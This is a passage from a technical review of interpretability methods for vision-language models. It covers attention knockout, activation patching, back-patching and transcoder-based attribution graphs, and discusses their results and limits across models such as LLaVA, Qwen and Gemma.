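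Zhang and Neo blocked about the same number of layers, so the width of the window can't explain why their results disagree. The difference in their measures may contribute. If the probability of the answer falls from 0.80 to 0.56, Zhang and colleagues count a 30 percent loss, but the model would usually still give the same answer, so Neo's measure, accuracy, would not change.

### Many heads at once

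Blocking a whole layer doesn't show which of its many attention heads carried the information. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried to find those heads in ten models from the LLaVA, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL families. For each model, they used 200 photographs whose main object the model named correctly.

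They first disabled one head at a time. In 80 percent of cases, no single head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5 percent of the effect on the answer's score. This could mean that every head contributes a little, or that other heads take over when one is disabled.

They therefore disabled many random sets of heads and fitted a linear model to the results:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = x \cdot \theta + b$$

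Each entry of $x$ is 1 if the corresponding head can read the image and 0 if it can't. The score $\pi$ is 1 with all heads working and 0 with none. The linear model's prediction of this score is $\hat{\pi}$, and $\theta$ gives each head's estimated contribution.

Suppose a model has only two heads and either one is enough for the right answer. The score is then 0 with both disabled and 1 in the other three cases. Disabling either head alone has no effect, so both look useless. Fitting the linear model to all four cases gives each head a contribution of 0.5.

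In the real models, the fit explained more than 77 percent of the variance on average. The important heads were mostly in the middle to late layers, and they weren't the heads with the most attention on the image. The models used similar heads for pictures of the same or similar objects, even when the objects differed in size and position. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this also held across photographs, sketches and clip art. These heads seem to respond more to what an object is than to how it looks.

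Kim and colleagues then disabled all the heads and enabled the most important ones until the score reached 0.8. In a second test, they started with all the heads enabled and disabled the most important ones until the score fell below 0.2. They had to disable many more heads in the second test than they had to enable in the first, and the difference was larger in bigger models. The models evidently had spare heads that could do the same work.

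The study also found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image information unexpectedly goes to the end of the prompt, and almost none goes to the words of the question. The prompt ends with the word "ASSISTANT" and a colon, which mark the start of the model's turn. When only these positions could attend to the image, the model kept 97.7 percent of the score that the selected heads could produce.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues, because "What is the main object in the image?" doesn't name anything to look up in the image. Kim and colleagues also kept only enough heads to reach a score of 0.8, so they could have left out weaker heads that carry image information to the question's words. Their result shows that image information doesn't need to pass through those words for this task, but the omitted heads may still carry it there in ordinary runs.

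It complicates the idea of a direct route. Neo and colleagues blocked attention only from the last position, so information could still reach that position through "ASSISTANT". When Salazar and colleagues changed the question's activations, they left out the corresponding tokens in Qwen3-VL's chat format. If an object's identity traveled through those tokens, it would have looked as if it were read directly.

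### When blocking gives the wrong picture

Salazar and colleagues also applied attention knockout to all layers of Qwen3-VL-4B. The table gives the change in accuracy on photographs, in percentage points.

| Task | Last position can't read image | Question can't read image | Last position can't read question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relation between two objects | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
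| Location of one object | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

Patching had shown that the answers normally follow the image and not the question, so the direct route does play a part in naming objects, despite the result in the first row. The model can also use the question's activations as a backup. When Salazar and colleagues replaced the picture with noise but kept those activations from the original run, the model still named the object 81.9 percent of the time. As with token ablation, a small loss doesn't show that the model ignores what was blocked.

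In the second row, blocking the question's attention to the image clearly hurts answers about relations, but blocking the last position's attention to the question hardly does. Salazar and colleagues suspect that the chat-format tokens, which they didn't block, relayed the information. They also leave open the possibility that the model switched to the direct route.

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes the same kind of leak. When the researchers blocked the answer position from attending to the question, punctuation and other tokens in between could still copy the question's content and pass it on, and accuracy fell only from 58.8 to 53.2 percent. Blocking one connection therefore measures only what it contributes beyond these indirect routes. To close them, a researcher would also have to block the tokens that pass the content on.

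Blocking a token that the model uses can also have little effect if another token can take over its role. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* studied a prompt in which either the token naming a shape or a later colon could connect the question to the image. The model kept its original answer in 67.2 percent of cases when the shape's token couldn't attend to the image. It did so in 99.4 percent when the colon couldn't, so blocking only the colon would have suggested that it had no role.

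Blocking also increases the target position's attention to everything that isn't blocked, because the remaining weights must add up to one. Suppose a position's attention weights are 0.40 for the image, 0.35 for the question and 0.25 for the marker that opens the text. Blocking the image raises the last two weights to 0.58 and 0.42. The answer may get worse partly because the position now receives too much information from the question and the marker.

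The effect is greatest when the blocked tokens include an attention sink. If a sink has a weight of 0.6, removing it multiplies all the other weights by 2.5, even though the sink added almost nothing to the output. Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison of objects and other regions while leaving unblocked about three visual tokens per image with unusually large norms. They still found the two stages, so those tokens don't explain the pattern. Kim and colleagues avoided the wider problem by replacing the image's keys and values with averages instead of setting the mask to minus infinity.

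Finally, a wide window makes it hard to tell which layer matters. A nine-layer window centered on layer 10 covers layers 6 to 14. If image information reached the question only at layer 10, blocking any window centered on layers 6 to 14 would cause a loss, so the effect of one layer would appear across nine. Zhang and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 15 layers and found both stages at each width, but the stages gradually merged as the windows widened. Very narrow windows can understate a layer's importance, because the model may transfer the same information one layer earlier or later.

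A window centered on layer 4 extends to layer 8, so some of the 60 percent loss in the first layers may come from later layers than the labels suggest. Kaduri and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B could get most of the information for a description from layers 4 to 20. In InternVL2-76B, the description stayed close to normal when all text positions could attend to the image only in layers 20 to 40, the second quarter of the model.

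### Captions in place of the picture

Zhang and colleagues ran a comparison that bears on whether models treat images like words. They replaced the pictures with detailed captions and gave them to Vicuna-13B, the language model LLaVA-1.5-13b was built from. Information from the question again reached the last position in the middle layers. But information from the captions also reached it directly in the lower layers, whereas in LLaVA almost none had come directly from the image.

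The later part of the route was similar for pictures and captions, but the earlier part differed. This could be because of how the model represents images, but there are two other possible explanations. LLaVA's training had altered the language model's weights, and a caption contains words that the last position might copy into the answer. Giving both the pictures and the captions to LLaVA would rule out the first explanation, and using captions that describe the answer without the answer word would make the second less likely.

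## Tracing circuits through vision and language

Attention knockout shows which positions exchange information, but not which parts of the model turn a picture of a red planet into the word "Mars". A circuit is the set of internal components that together carry out a task. Circuits offer another way to compare how a model processes images and words. For example, a model might count the bananas in a photograph with the same components it uses to count the word "banana" in a list, or with different ones.

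Researchers find circuits in two main ways. Activation patching swaps activations between runs to see which ones change the answer. Attribution graphs break the model's computation into features and estimate how strongly each feature drives the next.

### Patching between two pictures

Activation patching needs two pictures that lead to different answers to the same question, such as a circle and a star.

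1. Check that the model names both shapes correctly.
2. Run the model on the star and save its activations.
3. Run it on the circle, but at one layer replace some of the activations with those saved from the star.
4. Measure how far the answer moves from "circle" toward "star".

Salazar and colleagues measure the movement with a restoration score:

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{circle}}}{P_{\text{star}} - P_{\text{circle}}}$$

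The $P$ values are the probabilities of the answer "star" in the patched run, the normal circle run and the normal star run. If these are 0.47, 0.02 and 0.92, the score is 0.45/0.90, or 0.5. A score of 0 means that the patch left the probability of "star" unchanged from the circle run, and 1 means that it raised the probability to its level in the star run.

Patching every visual token at the input gives a score of 1 almost automatically, because it is equivalent to showing the model the other picture. How the score changes with depth is more informative. Qwen3-VL-4B normally names objects directly from the visual tokens, and patching those tokens kept working until late in the network. The model judges relations between objects through the question's token positions, and for these relations, patching the visual tokens stopped working after the middle layers.

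The result can therefore depend on which layer is patched. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) took activations from a run on a picture of a yellow banana and patched them into a run on a picture of a blue one, at one layer in each of nine models. Patching only the text positions changed 0 to 2 percent of the answers. Those positions may have held no information about the color at that layer but gained it at a later one.

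### Why matched pictures are hard to make

A researcher can replace "Paris" with "Rome" in a sentence without changing any other word. If both names have the same number of tokens, every position in one run has a counterpart in the other. But replacing a puppy with a goat in a photograph also changes the outline, the shadow and the visible grass. The vision encoder spreads these differences over many visual tokens, so copying activations from one run to the other may carry over much more than the animal.

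| How to make the pair | Example | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Find two photographs | A puppy and a goat, both lying on grass | Background, pose and size |
| Edit one with an image generator | A man sitting on sand, then on a chair | Errors such as extra fingers |
| Mirror a photograph | An object on the left, then on the right | The position of everything else |
| Draw simple shapes | A circle, then a star | Very little, but the pictures are unlike photographs |
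| Add noise to the visual tokens | A puppy, then noise | Everything |

*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) compared three of these methods on BLIP, an older model that answers questions about images. Paired photographs and generated edits both pointed to feed-forward steps in the early and middle layers, while noise pointed only to the last layer. The researchers consider noise unreliable, partly because other studies had found the middle layers important. That reasoning is slightly circular, and the agreement between the photographs and the edits is better evidence.

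Restoring a component's activation after adding noise shows whether the component carries any useful information about the image, while restoring it after swapping a puppy for a goat shows whether it carries the difference between the two animals. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses noise, adding enough to every visual token to reduce accuracy to chance. *V-SEAM* (2025) instead edits a single object, attribute or relation.

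### One task in images and in text

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) used a form of patching in *Same Task, Different Circuits* to compare how models do the same task with pictures and with text. They built picture and text versions of five tasks: counting objects, two-number arithmetic, naming the color of an object from its place in a row, recalling facts about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene. For counting, the model received either a list such as "book tree book cup" or a generated picture of the same objects. The researchers checked these pictures by hand because image generators often draw the wrong number of things. They also removed photographs that gave the answer away, such as one of a basketball player holding a ball.

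They studied Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. A component was either an attention head or a single neuron, at a particular position. There are far too many of these to patch one at a time, so they estimated each component's effect with gradients:

$$E(u) = \left|(a_u' - a_u)\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\partial D}{\partial a_u}\right|$$

Here $a_u$ is the component's activation on one input, and $a_u'$ is its activation on another input with a different answer. $D$ is the score of the first answer minus the score of the second. The gradient estimates how much $D$ changes per unit of activation, and the researchers averaged it over $k = 5$ blends of the two inputs. One calculation gives an estimate for every component.

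They then kept the highest-scoring components and replaced all the others with their activations from the other input. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that survives:

$$F = \frac{D_{\text{circuit}} - D_{\text{none}}}{D_{\text{full}} - D_{\text{none}}}$$

If $D$ is 6 in the full model, −4 with everything replaced and 4 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 8/10. For each task, the researchers took the smallest circuit that scored above 80 percent. The text circuits contained 7 percent of the components on average and the image circuits 15 percent, a difference they attribute to the larger number of image tokens. Another possible reason is that they chose the second picture at random from those with a different answer, so the two pictures usually differed in more than the answer.

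Next, they measured how much the two circuits for each task overlapped and swapped parts between them. They calculated overlap as intersection over union, rescaled so that random circuits of the same sizes would score 0.

| Positions | Average overlap | After exchanging this part |
|---|---|---|
| The picture or its text version | Near 0 | No better than random components |
| The question | 12% | Little loss |
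| The last position | 38% | Little loss |

Over the whole circuit, the two versions of a task shared about 18 percent of their components. This figure probably overstates how separate they are. If a text circuit with 7 percent of the model's components lay entirely inside an image circuit with 15 percent, their overlap, measured as intersection over union, would still be only 7/15, or 47 percent. The knockout experiments also showed that models have spare heads that can do the same work, so two searches could pick different heads for the same function.

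Nikankin and colleagues exchanged components between the picture and text versions. The question is worded almost identically in both, and components chosen for text processed it about as well as those chosen for pictures. The components that process the picture and its text version were not interchangeable at all. They conclude that models treat images and text differently mainly while processing the data itself, and do equivalent work afterwards.

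### Feeding later activations back

The models were usually less accurate on the pictures than on the matching text. At every layer, Nikankin and colleagues compared each picture's visual tokens with the tokens of the matching text. The similarity grew with depth, but much of the growth came after the later positions had already taken in information from the picture. The researchers suspected that the visual tokens became text-like too late to be useful.

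They tested this with back-patching, which involves running the model on a picture, saving the visual tokens' activations from a later layer, and running the model again with those activations inserted at an earlier layer. In Gemma, for example, the best setting for judging mood moved activations from around layer 23 to around layer 3. Back-patching raised accuracy on pictures by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32 percent of the accuracy gap between pictures and text. On 3,000 ordinary questions about photographs, it raised accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 points.

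The gains behind this average range from 0.3 points for Qwen2-VL on factual recall to 17.8 for Pixtral on mood, which accounts for about a quarter of the total gain. The researchers tried hundreds of combinations of layers and reported the best, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance.

A gain could also come from running the visual tokens through more layers. As a control, the researchers back-patched the text versions, which improved less than the image versions in about 79 percent of cases. But some text versions had little room to improve. Qwen2-VL already solved 99.2 percent of the arithmetic problems in text, compared with 67.6 percent in pictures. Further rounds of back-patching nearly always lowered accuracy, which is a better argument against the idea that more processing always helps.

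Comparing visual and text tokens at the same layer may also exaggerate how much early visual tokens differ from text. LatentLens found that visual tokens at the input already resemble text representations from the middle layers. Back-patching is consistent with both findings, because it shows only that visual tokens from later layers work better at an earlier layer than the ones originally there.

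### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Patching can show that a neuron matters without showing what it contributes. Attribution graphs try to provide a readable account of the steps in between. They rely on transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders. Instead of rebuilding its own input, a transcoder takes the input to a feed-forward step and predicts the step's output:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

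The features in $z$ therefore stand for what the step does, and a researcher can put the transcoder in its place. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to develop attribution graphs for Anthropic's text models. For a given prompt, they freeze the attention weights and the rescaling factors at the values the model actually computed. The influence of one feature on a later one is then a simple product:

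$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of the earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much the later feature $t$ rises per unit of $a_s$. The influences on a feature add up to its input. If a "Mars" feature receives 2 from a feature for red disks, 1 from a feature for the word "planet" and 1 from elsewhere, half of its input comes from the red-disk feature. Repeating this for every feature gives a graph that runs from the input tokens through the features to the possible next words.

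### The first graphs for a multimodal language model

In February 2026, Yang, Xiong and colleagues applied this method to Gemma-3-4B in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. They trained one transcoder for each of the model's 34 layers and allowed 48 active features per token. The training data consisted of 144,000 passages of text, 144,000 captioned ImageNet photographs and 72,000 images with questions and answers. Training took about 60 hours on eight H100 processors.

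Each of the 256 visual tokens enters the graph as a starting point, in the same way as a word. Gemma lets all the tokens of an image attend to each other, so the researchers changed the graph to allow links in both directions within the image. The transcoders are imperfect, and the graph records what each one misses:

$$e(x) = \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)$$

where $\text{MLP}(x)$ is the true output of the feed-forward step. This remainder becomes an error node. It can influence later features, but nothing in the graph explains where it came from.

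The researchers removed weak nodes and links, interpreted the remaining features by hand and grouped similar ones together. They describe four main cases.

- **Mars.** Visual features for planets led to a feature that responded to both the planet's appearance and its name. The planet features also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contained neither.
- **Six fingers.** The model said that a six-fingered hand had five. The graph linked the image to "5" through a visual feature for hands and the number five. The researchers found no active feature for six.
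- **Sea otter.** The picture activated features for sea lions, for animals with "sea" in their names, and for the Pacific coast where sea otters live.
- **Addition.** A picture of a simple sum activated features for numerals in the lower layers and features for mathematical operations higher up.

In these graphs, features that connected a thing's appearance to its meaning emerged only around layer 20. Earlier features mostly responded to either images or text. The addition case is a partial exception, since images activated numeral features in the lower layers. *Line of Sight* also found that shared features increase with depth, but the evidence here is the researchers' reading of a few graphs.

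### Swapping Mars for Earth

The researchers checked a circuit by changing features and observing the output. They gave the model the words "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars, suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers, and turned on features they had found using a picture of Earth. Later features and the model's answer changed to Earth.

The Earth features can evidently steer the answer in this setup. But Yang and colleagues made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show whether the Mars features were necessary. They also intervened on a version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its feed-forward steps, so the original model might respond differently. They judged the results by inspection rather than by a success rate.

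The six-finger case is less certain. As with sparse autoencoders, a missing feature for six may mean only that the transcoder failed to learn one. Yang and colleagues suspect that the vision encoder doesn't convey the sixth finger properly. A linear probe trained to count fingers from the visual tokens would test this directly.

A second study, *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026), used the same model and added a negative control. It paired photographs with questions that didn't need them, such as "What is 20 + 30?" The graphs for these pairs had very few links from the image to the answer. Removing the image regions that the transcoders ranked highest had almost no effect, but removing any other regions should have had just as little.

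They also tested whether a graph's shape could reveal a hallucinated answer. Using 150 answers, they trained a classifier on five measurements, including path length and how concentrated the activity was. It scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.55 for random guessing. The graphs seem to contain some information about errors, but too little for a reliable detector.

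### Why pictures make worse graphs

With 48 features per token and 34 layers, the 256 visual tokens can have up to 417,792 active features, compared with 8,160 for five words. Yang and colleagues limited each graph to 7,500 features, less than 2 percent of the possible total for the image, and often found many near-duplicates among those features.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) had the same problem inside vision encoders. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, they averaged each feature over all the image's tokens. This keeps the graph small enough to read but discards where in the image each feature appeared, so the graph could show that a cup contributed to an answer but not which of two cups did.

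Image features are also harder to name than text features, for which a researcher can read the words around each activation. A visual token can be traced only to a patch, and its vector may include information from elsewhere in the image. Yang and colleagues used maps of the encoder's attention to see what each token might contain, but the maps sometimes missed the relevant region. Interpreting about 1,000 features for one graph took 20 hours of processor time, compared with 20 minutes to compute the graph.

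Frozen attention is probably a bigger problem for questions about images than for captions. A graph can show that information moved from a visual token to the word "cup", but not why the model read that token instead of another. In Gemma, a question that follows the image can't change the visual tokens, so the model must use attention to select the relevant ones. For "What is to the left of the cup?", finding the cup and looking to its left may be most of the task, and the graph doesn't explain how the model does either. Ameisen and colleagues found the same weakness in text. When a model answered a multiple-choice question, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt without explaining how the model identified B as correct.

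Yang and colleagues' graphs start after the vision encoder, which may already have recognized the object. Kim, Kim and colleagues show that researchers can also trace this earlier stage. Their circuits' faithfulness, averaged over a range of circuit sizes, was 94.1 percent in a standard image classifier and 82.3 percent in CLIP.

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained transcoders on CLIP that usually captured 89 to 95 percent of the variance in the feed-forward outputs. The transcoders worked best as replacements in the later layers, or when they replaced the outputs only for the token that summarizes the whole image. LLaVA and Gemma read the patch tokens instead, so joining a circuit graph of the vision encoder to one of the language model would also require good replacements for the outputs at those tokens.

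### How much of the behavior the graphs explain

Yang and colleagues give no figure for how much of Gemma's behavior their graphs explain. To simplify the graphs, they kept the most influential nodes, up to 80 percent of the total influence, and links up to 98 percent. These thresholds don't measure accuracy, and the total includes influence from error nodes, which explain none of the model's behavior.

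The best available figures come from text models. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward steps of an 18-layer model with transcoders whose features could write to several later layers. On prompts where the original model was right but not very confident, the replacement chose the same next word half the time.

Individual graphs avoid this mismatch by adding the errors back, which makes the output exactly match the original model's for that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the graph is correct. Ameisen and colleagues use two other scores. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than errors. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence traceable all the way back to the prompt.

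| Transcoders, for one text prompt | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Features can write to several layers | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Features write to one layer, as in the Gemma study | 0.78 | 0.37 |

In the second case, most of the influence on the answer began at error nodes partway through the model. Image graphs could score higher or lower. Simplifying a graph lowers its completeness further. For another prompt, reducing the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered it from 0.87 to 0.70.

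Ameisen and colleagues also removed features from the original model to test the graphs' predictions. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. They also made the same change in the original model and in the graph's version of it. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged as errors accumulated. A short step in a graph is therefore more trustworthy than a chain from the image to the answer.

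Damianos and colleagues' transcoders left only 4.9 percent of the variance unexplained on average, but the missing part could still matter to the answer. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) ran experiments on text in several models, including Gemma 3 4B. They kept only the most active neurons in a layer and trained a small linear correction. These neurons reconstructed the layer's output much worse than transcoders did but reproduced the model's predictions better.

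They also found that many transcoder features closely match single neurons. In the later layers, these features accounted for more than half of all feature activity. The other features varied more between training runs and made up nearly all the activity in Gemma's early layers. If this also holds for pictures, the early steps in the Mars graph could look different with another set of transcoders. Training a second set and tracing the same picture would show which steps reappear.
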